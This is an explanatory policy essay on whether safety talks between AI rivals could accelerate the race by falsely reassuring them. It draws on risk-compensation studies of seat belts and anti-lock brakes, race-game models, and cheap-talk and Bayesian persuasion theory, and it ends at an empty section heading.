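# Can AI safety dialogue speed up the race by reassuring rivals falsely?

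## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Governments and companies that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also talk to each other about its dangers. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI (*China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, 2026). The competition continued even so. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a technology rivalry that intensified over three years as generative AI spread, with American policy focused on slowing the Chinese companies that build advanced models. A 2026 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington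 research institute, reported that the two governments had agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, and also described "an accelerating race."

That order of events doesn't establish cause. The quarrel was older than the statement and had already come up in the talks. When Chinese and American envoys met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first official bilateral dialogue on AI, the Chinese side reportedly complained about American export controls on advanced chips, and the American side about possible Chinese misuse of AI, according to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024). The two countries would very likely have kept competing even if nobody had signed anything. Whether talking makes them compete harder is a separate, more difficult question.

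Safety dialogue means talks about the dangers of AI between rival states or developers (the companies and laboratories that build the most capable AI systems). The simplest form is a joint statement. China, the European Union and the United States signed one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, when they seemed to agree on very little else, according to the University of Southampton's *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). A shared evaluation goes further. It is a test of an AI system that rivals run together, run on each other's systems, or accept from a common tester. An incident channel lets one side warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends work on shared evaluations and incident channels, as well as joint or parallel exercises that rehearse system failures and misreadings.

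People who favour such talks usually expect rivals to cooperate on safety while they compete. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* urges Washington to cooperate with China on risk and says it can do so "without giving up on vigorous competition". The Carnegie article recommends modest goals under the name "AI safety in parallel". The opposing argument is that cooperation and competition interfere with each other, because talks make rivals feel safer than they are and so lead them to speed up.

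### The four steps

Spelled out, the argument has four steps.

1. Dialogue lowers perceived risk, which is the probability of catastrophe that decision-makers believe in.
2. Perceived risk falls by more than actual risk falls. The difference is false reassurance.
3. Because they perceive less risk, the parties go faster.
4. The extra speed adds more danger than the cooperation removes.

Going faster here means moving towards racing, which means advancing capability as fast as possible because a rival may otherwise get there first. The alternative is pacing, which means advancing capability only as fast as safety measures improve.

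The argument holds only if every step is true, and none of them is obvious. A declaration by governments that AI could cause a catastrophe may well frighten a minister who had never thought about it. If dialogue raises perceived risk, the argument fails at the first step. It also fails if the reassurance is justified. An incident channel that stops an accident from turning into a war makes the world safer, and officials are right to worry less because of it, provided they don't relax more than it warrants.

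The claim that less fear would speed up the race assumes that fear was slowing someone down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, which is that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to lag behind a rival. A government that thinks this way would race whether or not anyone had reassured it. Position in the race may also matter more than danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment that put people in a two-player race. Unsafe moves brought larger immediate rewards and faster progress, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The main result, as the title states, is that falling behind drove unsafe development.

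A race can speed up without becoming more dangerous. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models technology races in which an outside party rewards those who follow safety measures. In several scenarios, the rewards may speed up development while the choices stay safe. Anyone who observes that a race sped up after talks therefore still has to show that the added speed did more harm than the talks prevented.

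### Risk per step and number of steps

A little arithmetic shows how the last step could come out either way. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that AI development consists of separate risky steps, such as the training of a more capable system, and that each carries the same probability *p* of catastrophe. The chance of surviving one step is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

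total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Situation | Risk per step | Steps | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dialogue | 2% | 10 | 18.3% |
| Cooperation, same number of steps | 1.5% | 10 | 14.0% |
| Cooperation, a few more steps | 1.5% | 12 | 16.6% |
| Cooperation, many more steps | 1.5% | 15 | 20.3% |
| Talk that changes nothing, many more steps | 2% | 15 | 26.1% |

Cooperation that cuts the danger of each step by a quarter is worth having as long as the parties keep roughly to their old pace. The two survival chances are equal when 0.985^*n* = 0.98^10, which gives *n* ≈ 13.4. The rivals are therefore still slightly better off than without dialogue at 13 steps, but worse off at 14. When the probabilities are small, the break-even number of steps grows by about the ratio of the old danger to the new one, here 2 to 1.5, so taking about a third more steps cancels the gain.

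This behaviour is called risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become, or seems to have become, safer. In the table, 12 steps is partial compensation, because some of the safety gain remains. Compensation is full at 13.4 steps and more than full at 15. The argument against dialogue requires more than full compensation. The last row describes cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody. Cheap talk gives the parties no safety gain to use up, so every additional step is a pure loss.

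False belief affects the total risk by changing *n*, the number of steps rivals choose to take. Suppose rivals will accept a total risk of 18.3% and go as fast as that allows. If cooperation cuts the danger per step to 1.5% and they judge this correctly, they take 13.4 steps and are as exposed as before. If the talks instead persuade them that the danger has halved to 1%, they take about 20 steps, believing that their exposure has not changed, and the true total is about 26%. Rivals who behave this way compensate fully for the added safety when their belief is accurate, and end up worse off only when they are mistaken. Under other assumptions about what rivals want, they can more than compensate without any mistake, so evidence that dialogue misleads nobody would not quite settle whether it is safe.

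In the formula, speed raises total risk only if it increases the number of risky steps or the danger of each. Rivals who take the same ten steps in five years instead of ten face the same 18.3% risk, unless the slower schedule would have given safety researchers time to make the later steps less dangerous, as it plausibly would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would probably shorten the time available for the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and draw time and resources away from safety research. So *n* is best read as the number of steps the rivals take before safety measures catch up.

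### Reassured about what?

So far "reassurance" has meant the belief that AI systems are less likely to cause a catastrophe. Dialogue can also reassure each side that its rival will not rush ahead in secret or exploit a pause. This is closer to what many diplomats want from the talks. Tsinghua CISS hopes that small technical exchanges will help rebuild "a minimal level of trust" between the two countries. Such trust should slow a race, since a state that expects its rival to hold back has less reason to hurry.

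*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing flat out). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard rate, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. This rate stays the same or rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

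Whether two firms race or pace themselves depends on how large the hazard is. Economists call a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium when neither side can gain by departing from it alone. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot sustain a joint slowdown. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. In between, both are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

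Fudenberg and Koh's firms know the true hazard, so applying the result to mistaken beliefs is an extension of their model, though a natural one. If talks convince both sides that a high hazard is low, they will race as low-hazard firms do. If talks instead convince each side that the other means to hold back, without changing estimates of the hazard, they could help both settle on pacing in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Dialogue that reveals those capabilities would therefore make restraint easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

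One event can provide both kinds of reassurance. When a rival's system passes a shared evaluation, the other side learns about the system and also learns that the rival was willing to have it tested. The argument against dialogue holds only if the effect on beliefs about the technology outweighs the effect on beliefs about the rival. Trust in a rival can also be misplaced, but the immediate result is that the side that trusts too much slows down and loses ground. Critics of Cold War arms control feared roughly this, and called it the lulling effect.

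### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Moral hazard also leads people to take more risk, but for a different reason. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes risk compensation to an action becoming less likely to do harm, and moral hazard to the harm shifting from the decision-maker to another party. If a developer trains a larger system because new tests make an accident look less likely, that is risk compensation. If it does so because it expects taxpayers to cover the damage, that is moral hazard, even if its estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

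Moral licensing is the tendency to feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. An executive who signs a safety pledge might then feel entitled to cut a test short, even though their opinion of the risk has not changed. Correcting their beliefs about the danger would not remove that sense of entitlement.

A government or company may also use talks deliberately as cover. It knows that the danger has not changed, intends to race anyway, and joins the dialogue to keep critics and regulators quiet. The racing party is not deceived, though others may well be. More accurate information would slow a party that has fooled itself but not one that is using talks as cover, so the two cases need different remedies.

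A fourth argument is that safety research can cause harm by slowing careful developers relative to careless ones. The online essay *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe) argues that careful laboratories lose time by voluntarily adopting new safeguards, while reckless ones ignore them, pull ahead, attract the investment and end up leading the field. This could happen even if every laboratory judged the risk accurately.

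### Who has made the claim

Critics of the international AI summits say that the meetings did little to reduce actual risk. That is only half of what false reassurance requires, because the meetings must also have reassured someone. One reaction to the Bletchley summit in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* was that "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* noted that 28 countries had agreed on shared risks and research cooperation, but found a clear lack of steps towards regulation. After the Paris summit of February 2025, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence institute RUSI, complained that the series had turned to boosterism while the risks remained. RUSI also describes a loss of caution, but attributes it to a summit that had turned away from safety, which is nearly the opposite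 of being reassured by safety talk.

The charge of false comfort is much plainer in the dispute over companies' voluntary policies. A responsible scaling policy is a set of rules that a developer writes for itself, tying the training and release of more capable systems to test results. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* accuses the framework of "selling a rosy and misleading picture of the risk landscape". It objects that the policies set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and have no systematic procedure for finding risks that nobody thought to test for, yet the word "responsible" suggests that the risks are under control. The essay proposes renaming them "Voluntary Safety Commitments". *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* adds the political complaint that lenient treatment of the leading laboratories forestalls stronger reactions, and that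 Anthropic, one of those laboratories, judges for itself whether the binding triggers in its current policy have been met.

Individual companies adopt such policies on their own, so the policies are at most loosely related to dialogue between rivals. The people they might reassure are also largely outsiders, legislators and the public, who could have slowed the developers down. The third step could work through these outsiders, if they apply less pressure and developers speed up as a result, but this route is less direct than a developer losing its own fear. *RSPs are pauses done right* defends the policies as a necessary first step towards restraint because they make further scaling depend on passing evaluations. If a developer does stop when it fails an evaluation, the policy has actually improved safety.

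Race theorists supply the later steps. Fudenberg and Koh show that low danger can sustain a race that high danger would prevent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe come closest to the whole claim because they apply the idea to communication between rivals. They warn that sharing incremental safety insights "could backfire in some situations because of risk compensation". But the states in their model know how dangerous each option is, so the backfire comes from a real safety improvement that the states understand correctly. It doesn't involve the first two steps.

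None of these writers puts all four steps together. The critics of summits and company policies describe reassurance with little substance behind it, but do not show that anyone sped up because of it. The theorists explain why technology that looks safer might lead to a faster and more dangerous race, but assume that the players judge the danger correctly. The argument that dialogue speeds up the race by falsely reassuring rivals combines these parts, and evidence for one part is not evidence for the others.

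## When do people take more risk because they feel safer?

Most of the research on this question is about driving. In 1975 the American economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the car safety rules of the 1960s had saved any lives. The rules required seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without the rules. Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to project the death rate without them, allowing for factors such as alcohol, speed and income. The actual rate was no lower than the projected one, according to the literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006). Fewer people inside cars died than projected, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

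Peltzman explained this as a trade-off between safety and what he called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and carelessness. Driving more intensely adds less risk in a safer car, so drivers do more of it. His theory does not predict how much more, and they could easily keep most of the added safety.

Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, which he called risk homeostasis. He argued that people keep comparing the danger they feel with the amount they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. If he is right, a safety measure has no lasting effect unless it changes how much danger people will accept. Rivals who settle on a fixed total risk and go as fast as it allows behave as Wilde describes. Vrolix reports that the theory doesn't explain how people decide how much danger to accept or how anyone could measure that amount, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

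Other economists soon disputed Peltzman's result. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting but estimated that the engineering gains were far larger. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" in the Chicago Booth interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response.

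### Seat belts and the people outside the car

A driver's seat belt does nothing directly for a pedestrian. When more drivers wear belts, pedestrian deaths should therefore stay the same unless belts make drivers careless, which should raise them. Several early studies found a rise, including Harvey and Durbin's analysis of the 1983 British belt law and Evans and Graham's analysis of all 50 American states, both of which Vrolix summarises. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant rise. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated that analysis and added 22 years of data.

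| Study | Data | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey and Durbin | Britain, 1969–1984 | 23% fewer casualties among drivers | 7.8% more pedestrian deaths, 13.4% more cyclist deaths |
| Evans and Graham | 50 US states, 1975–1987 | about 8% fewer deaths | 8.7% more pedestrian deaths, 14.3% more cyclist deaths (in states with weaker enforcement) |
| Cohen and Einav | US, 1983–1997 | 4–6% fewer deaths | no significant change |
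| Anderson and colleagues | US, 1983–2019 | 5–9% fewer deaths under strict laws | no significant change in most models |

Even the studies that found belt laws made driving more careless found that this offset only part of the benefit. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died on American roads each year in the period Cohen and Einav studied. If belt laws cut deaths inside cars by 8%, they saved about 2,800 lives. If they raised every kind of death outside cars by 14.3%, the highest figure in Evans and Graham's results, they caused about 715 deaths. Deaths outside cars would have had to rise by 56% to cancel the gain. This is a rough calculation that mixes figures from two studies, but the gap is wide.

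Cohen and Einav had two main objections to the earlier work. A study of deaths before and after one law cannot separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the time. In studies that used data on actual belt use, belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless, because people are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by looking only at changes in belt use caused by the laws, which different states adopted in different years. They reproduced some of the earlier evidence of compensation, but it lost its statistical significance after this correction.

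They also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, well below the federal government's figure of 5,536. A gap like that could arise even if belts don't make drivers more careless, because risk-averse people are the most likely to obey a belt law and probably had fewer serious crashes to begin with.

The question is not fully settled. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, most of their models showed more deaths among people outside cars after a state moved from weaker to stricter enforcement. Their main estimates, which weight states equally, don't show this increase.

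### Anti-lock brakes

Compensation was much stronger for anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels turning under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without them. The cabs were otherwise identical, and the random assignment meant that drivers' preferences for one kind of brake could not explain the results. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Their drivers went faster, took sharper turns, kept less accurately to their lanes and got into more situations where someone had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Aschenbrenner and Biehl thought the drivers had used up the safety benefit in six ways, one of which was paying less attention because they felt safer.

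Taxi drivers in Oslo behaved similarly. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front at a gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, according to Vrolix. At 80 kilometres an hour, that is about 49 metres instead of 62. A study that followed the same drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992 found that they took enough extra risk to cancel the "modest" benefits of both airbags and anti-lock brakes, Purdue News reported.

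Accident totals alone can mislead, because a safety device can fail to reduce accidents for reasons other than riskier driving. Evans and Gerrish, whose work Vrolix also covers, found that on wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because they stop sooner than the driver behind expects. That cancels most of the benefit without anyone taking more risk. On dry roads, however, the same cars were 23% more likely to run into a moving vehicle ahead, which is hard to explain unless their drivers were going faster or following more closely. The Munich and Oslo studies are more persuasive than accident counts because the researchers watched how people drove.

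Better brakes change driving more than seat belts do, and Lund and O'Neil suggested that this is because brakes help prevent accidents, while seat belts limit injuries. Drivers feel the difference in better brakes every time they press the pedal, and learn how much later they can brake. They get no such feedback from a seat belt until they crash. Studies of airbags fit this explanation only loosely. One comparison of American insurance claims found that injury claims rose after manufacturers fitted airbags in only two of the four periods it examined.

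If the same distinction holds for AI, shared evaluations should cause more risk compensation than incident channels. Evaluations are meant to make accidents less likely and give engineers results they can act on, whereas incident channels mostly limit the damage after something has gone wrong and go unnoticed in developers' daily work.

### When the reassurance is only information

The drivers in these studies had better equipment, but dialogue may provide only information, such as a statement, a test result or an impression of the other side's intentions. The question is then whether people act on a belief about safety that doesn't match the facts.

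Klebelsberg's model, as described by Vrolix, separates objective safety from subjective safety, meaning how safe people feel. Accidents become more common when the feeling of safety improves more than actual safety, and less common in the reverse case. For example, clearing the view at a road junction makes it objectively safer, but drivers may then approach so much faster that the accident rate goes up. False reassurance about AI would similarly increase the feeling of safety more than actual safety.

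An experiment by Grant and Smiley with 81 Canadian drivers suggests that people may take more risk when they know about a protection. Drivers who had been shown that anti-lock brakes gave them extra control took a curve faster and accelerated harder than drivers who hadn't. The first group had also practised braking, so they learned partly from experience, not just from being told.

Telling people about a system's limits may not be enough to correct their trust in it. Nilsson used a driving simulator to test adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind slower traffic. The system could not handle a stationary queue. Drivers using it knew about its limits, yet they reacted too late and hit the queue more often than drivers without it. Nilsson thought they had expected the system to handle the queue.

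#### Medical screening

Medical screening is closer to a shared evaluation, because a competent tester's honest report may still leave someone too confident. *Psychological costs of inadequate cervical smear test results* describes a postal survey of women who had been screened for signs of cervical cancer. Almost a quarter of those with a normal result wrongly believed that they definitely did not have cancer, when a normal result only makes cancer less likely. An official who learns that a rival's AI system passed its tests could likewise conclude that the system is definitely safe.

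The wording of a test result may contribute to misunderstanding. Britain's National Health Service required its screening programme to use the phrase "normal smear result". In *Women's understanding of a “normal smear test result”*, Marteau, Senior and Sasieni (2001) asked women to imagine receiving this result, and tested how different explanations of the remaining risk affected what they understood. This approach assumes that the writer of a results letter can influence whether readers misunderstand it. Anyone who reports AI test results to a foreign government could run a similar trial first. The paper called for more research of this kind.

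Screening can also alarm people. Women in the survey became more anxious and concerned after an inadequate result, meaning the sample gave no usable answer. A joint AI evaluation that ended inconclusively might likewise leave both sides more worried.

This evidence bears on the first two steps of the argument against dialogue, which are about belief, and much less on the third. A woman who wrongly thinks she is free of cancer puts herself in greater danger only if she behaves differently, for example by ignoring symptoms. The behaviour of Aschenbrenner and Biehl's taxi drivers is well documented, but what they believed about the brakes is harder to know, so linking findings about belief to findings about behaviour requires an inference.

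#### Symbols and other people's precautions

A mere sign of safety may be enough to make people take more risk. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants they would be wearing an eye-tracking device, which was mounted on a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk-taking and sensation seeking, although the helmet couldn't protect them from anything in the tasks. Gamble and Walker think the helmet unconsciously brought ideas of safety to mind.

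A joint statement with no practical content resembles that helmet. But a laboratory score is weak evidence about decisions that governments spend months preparing, and studies of actual cyclists have mixed results. A 2023 paper on Israeli drivers, *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations*, reviews several. In one, helmets had no effect on speed, while in another, men rode faster with helmets but women did not. A meta-analysis found limited evidence of any negative effect.

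People can also relax when they see that someone else has taken a precaution. In a study during the COVID-19 pandemic, people came closer to someone who was wearing a face mask, but *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* concludes that this compensation for the mask's protection was "at best partial". Similarly, a developer might become less careful after watching a rival submit to testing.

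Other researchers have reported that taking one precaution can lead people to take others. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) cite a study in which people who wore masks outdoors, where no rule required it, also kept further away from others than people without masks did. In a study of delivery drivers they also describe, two groups met a safety target, but the drivers who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues believe that having a choice made the difference. The driver study is better evidence than the mask study, which may simply show that careful people both wear masks and keep their distance. Governments sign joint statements voluntarily, so it is possible that signing one leads to further restraint.

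Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people take before possible exposure to HIV to prevent infection. A common worry is that those who take it will have riskier sex. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) objects that researchers use "risk compensation" and "disinhibition" as if they meant the same thing. People who compensate are still weighing danger against benefit, while disinhibited people have stopped holding back, for instance because they are drunk and no longer care. A government set on winning the AI race whatever the danger would be disinhibited.

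People can also become more careful because they feel less safe, though the effect may not last. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply. The usual explanation is that drivers expected the change to be dangerous and took great care. Accident rates returned to their old level within about a year, once people had got used to the change. A frightening joint declaration about AI might also slow its signatories only temporarily.

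### Would a state or a developer compensate?

In a 2000 lecture surveying this field, the traffic-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed four conditions for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. People must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and be free to do so. If any of these is missing, compensation is unlikely. Hedlund had individual road users in mind, so applying his conditions to AI is an analogy, but it helps to distinguish between forms of dialogue.

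**Noticing.** Officials notice a statement they negotiated themselves, but they probably do not see it as protection. The 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear weapons did not make any AI system safer to train, and nobody choosing the size of the next training run had reason to think it did. A shared evaluation is easier to mistake for protection because it produces a result about a particular system. Gamble and Walker's helmet experiment casts some doubt on whether people must recognise protection to respond to it, since participants did not recognise the helmet as protection and seem to have taken more risk anyway.

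Hedlund's idea of **being affected** covers both practical effects and changes in how dangerous something feels. A joint statement has almost no practical effect on a developer's work, but it might still leave officials feeling safer or more alarmed. A successful evaluation can affect the work directly if managers treat it as permission to proceed. An incident channel will probably matter more to the officials responsible for crises than to the engineers who decide how fast to build.

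**Motive** looks like the easiest condition to meet. Taxi drivers can gain time and fares by driving faster, and a developer that gets ahead can gain customers, investment and influence. States can also gain military advantage. But a motive leads to compensation only if fear was holding the party back, as the argument's third step assumes. Elvik, another road-safety researcher whom Vrolix cites, made this a separate condition. For example, drivers will speed up when a narrow road is widened if the narrowness had made them slow down, but not otherwise.

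**Freedom.** Drivers can choose their speed because police enforce traffic laws only loosely. Developers have similar freedom wherever no binding rule sets the pace of AI development. In practice, though, a company that is already using every advanced chip it can buy cannot go much faster, whatever it believes about the danger. It could still take more risk by spending less time on testing or moving staff from safety to capability work, which would be harder for outsiders to see than a faster release schedule.

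Under Hedlund's conditions, a joint statement alone is unlikely to make developers take more risk, but a shared evaluation that they treat as clearance to proceed is much more likely to. Making dialogue more substantial may therefore not avoid the problem, because the more seriously people take a safety measure, the more likely they are to adjust their behavior to it. But a measure people take seriously is also more likely to provide some real safety.

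### How large is the effect, and does it carry over?

In the road studies, compensation is usually partial and sometimes absent. Anti-lock brakes are the main case where it appears roughly complete, and the Munich taxis are the best evidence for this. Measures that made things worse overall are much harder to find, though researchers have found increases in particular kinds of accident. In Australia, for example, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 36% more likely to run off the road, but they had fewer collisions of other kinds and the net change in crash risk was zero. Some work on American cars with airbags points to an overall increase in danger, though the yearly results were mixed. Wilde's theory that people always compensate fully over time does not fit the seat-belt data. Evans and Graham rejected it for that reason, though they still found some careless driving.

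If AI dialogue improves safety, this evidence makes it unlikely that the parties will take on enough extra risk to outweigh the gain. But if dialogue only reassures them, even a small increase in risk-taking leaves them less safe than before. Road research has mostly measured how much of a real safety benefit people lose by taking more risk. Gamble and Walker's helmet study is one of the few tests of reassurance without protection, and it tested something very different from how states make decisions.

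None of these studies observed an organisation deciding how much risk to take. The Munich cabs belonged to a company, but individual drivers chose how to drive them. In a government or a large developer, the people who attend talks rarely set the pace of research, and their reassurance might not reach the people who do. Safety staff and lawyers may also object to a hasty decision. But a leader with misplaced confidence can set a budget and a deadline that hundreds of people then have to follow. Averages from thousands of drivers do not show which of these would happen at a handful of developers.

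Drivers also brake many times a day and have near misses, so they find out without much harm when they have misjudged a new car. A developer that wrongly believes its systems are safe may train several generations of them without a disaster, and take each one as confirmation that it was right.

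## Why would rivals believe reassurance that is false?

A government that distrusts a competitor enough to race against it is unlikely to take that competitor's word about safety. Economists' formal models of communication capture this suspicion and support a serious objection to the argument against dialogue. If rivals reason well, assurances they can't verify should hardly move them, and real evidence should not mislead them in any consistent direction.

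### When the speaker wants to be believed

Suppose country A has built a new AI system. Officials in country B think there is a 40% chance that the system is dangerous, so they restrict chip sales to A. A wants the restrictions lifted whether or not the system is dangerous, so it announces that the system is safe.

If B believed such announcements, A would make the same one about a dangerous system, because it costs nothing and B can't check it. B's officials can work this out. They expect to hear "safe" in either case, so hearing it tells them nothing. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the chance of danger after the announcement at

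(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4,

which is where B started.

Talk can be informative when the two sides want some of the same things. If A and B would prefer the same response to every possible state of affairs, A can tell the truth and B can believe it, but if one side's gain is always the other's loss, B learns nothing from what A says (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*). In between, the better-informed side reports only the range in which the truth lies, such as "low danger" or "high danger" (Crawford and Sobel, *Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982). AI rivals are also in between, since both would lose from a catastrophe but each would like to be ahead. The theory therefore roughly predicts vague communiqués, from which a sensible reader can learn a little.

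If A only wants to win, it should prefer B to be frightened of the technology, because fear may make B slow down. B therefore has more reason to distrust A's warnings about AI than its reassurances, unless A wants something else, such as chips. The best-known joint statement, signed at Bletchley in 2023, was a warning. If it reassured anyone, it probably did so by suggesting that governments had the problem under control, and B's officials have no more reason to take that on trust.

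### What a rational observer can expect from evidence

Now suppose B can see the result of a test it trusts. The test passes 90% of safe systems but also 25% of dangerous ones. Out of 100 systems like A's, B expects 60 to be safe and 40 to be dangerous, so 54 safe systems and 10 dangerous ones would pass.

| Result | Systems out of 100 | Chance of danger after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 64 | 10/64, or 15.6% |
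| Fail | 36 | 30/36, or 83.3% |

A pass reassures B and a failure alarms it, but the average of the two new estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.64 × 15.6% + 0.36 × 83.3% = 40%, B's original estimate. This holds for any test because a rational person's expected belief after seeing evidence equals the belief held beforehand. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) build their theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* on this fact. If B's officials could predict that a round of talks would leave them less worried, they should be less worried already.

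A rational observer can still be wrong in a particular case. In the example, ten dangerous systems pass the test and B relaxes about each of them, though B knows that about one pass in six is a mistake. If A's system is dangerous, it has a 25% chance of passing, which lowers B's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous to 15.6%, and a 75% chance of failing, which raises the estimate to 83.3%. The average is 66%, so honest evidence about a dangerous system should, on average, make B more afraid of it. Dialogue can falsely reassure rivals as a general tendency only if somebody misreads the evidence.

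### Results that nobody publishes

Listeners are most likely to misread reassurance when some results are hidden from them. Economists, including Kartik in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, distinguish cheap talk from disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. A joint evaluation with optional publication is closer to disclosure. For example, A could run the test up to three times and publish only a pass.

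If the runs are independent, a dangerous system now has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three runs (1 − 0.75³), and a safe one is almost certain to. The chance that the system is dangerous, given the published pass, is about 28%. Officials who think that A ran the test only once will put it at 15.6%, underestimating the danger by nearly half even though the published pass is genuine.

A careful listener asks how many times A ran the test and treats a refusal to answer as a bad sign. Real listeners may not do this. Some of the women in the smear-test survey read too much into a normal result even though nobody had hidden anything from them. An intelligence service has more practice than a patient at noticing what others leave out, so selective disclosure seems more likely to mislead a busy minister or a newspaper than the specialists who advise on a rival's programme.

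### Changing a decision without fooling anyone

Dialogue could also lead to more risk-taking while everybody's beliefs stay accurate. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of any investigation, but decides what to investigate and how.

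The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the guilty 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and incriminates an innocent person with probability 3/7.

| Out of 100 defendants | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing that 70% are innocent. Half of those convicted are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge understands how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way.

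The same numbers work for AI. Suppose an authority thinks 30% of new systems are safe, and lets a system proceed if it is at least as likely to be safe as dangerous. Without a test, it stops all of them. If the developer chooses the test, it can get 60 of every 100 systems through, 30 of them dangerous. The authority believes nothing false, and by its own standard it is no worse off, because it decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100 with or without the test. People who would have demanded much stronger evidence of safety than even odds are worse off. So a test can let more dangerous systems through even without the second step of the argument, that perceived risk falls by more than actual risk.

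This requires the developer to fix the test in advance and report whatever it finds. If someone can influence the tester, the effect weakens. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses reports from an official body, such as a central bank, that is sometimes independent and sometimes releases whatever message a political leader wants. In the AI example, suppose the tester passes every system when the developer has influenced it and makes no mistakes otherwise. A pass will then persuade the authority only if the tester is independent at least four times in seven. Below that, more than 30 of the 70 dangerous systems pass, so a system that passes is more likely to be dangerous than safe. A tester with a moderately good reputation is therefore more useful to a developer seeking clearance than one that everybody knows is captured.

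Leaders might also want to believe the reassurance. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a link to behavioural economics research on people who care about what they believe and choose their information accordingly. A president who has promised growth from AI may read the hopeful communiqué and skip the technical annex. Without the dialogue, that president could probably find comfort elsewhere, for instance from a favoured executive, so the talks would add something only if they made the comfortable view easier to defend against doubtful advisers. Officials whose budgets depend on a hostile rival, however, may prefer to think the worst of it.

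### Who has to be reassured?

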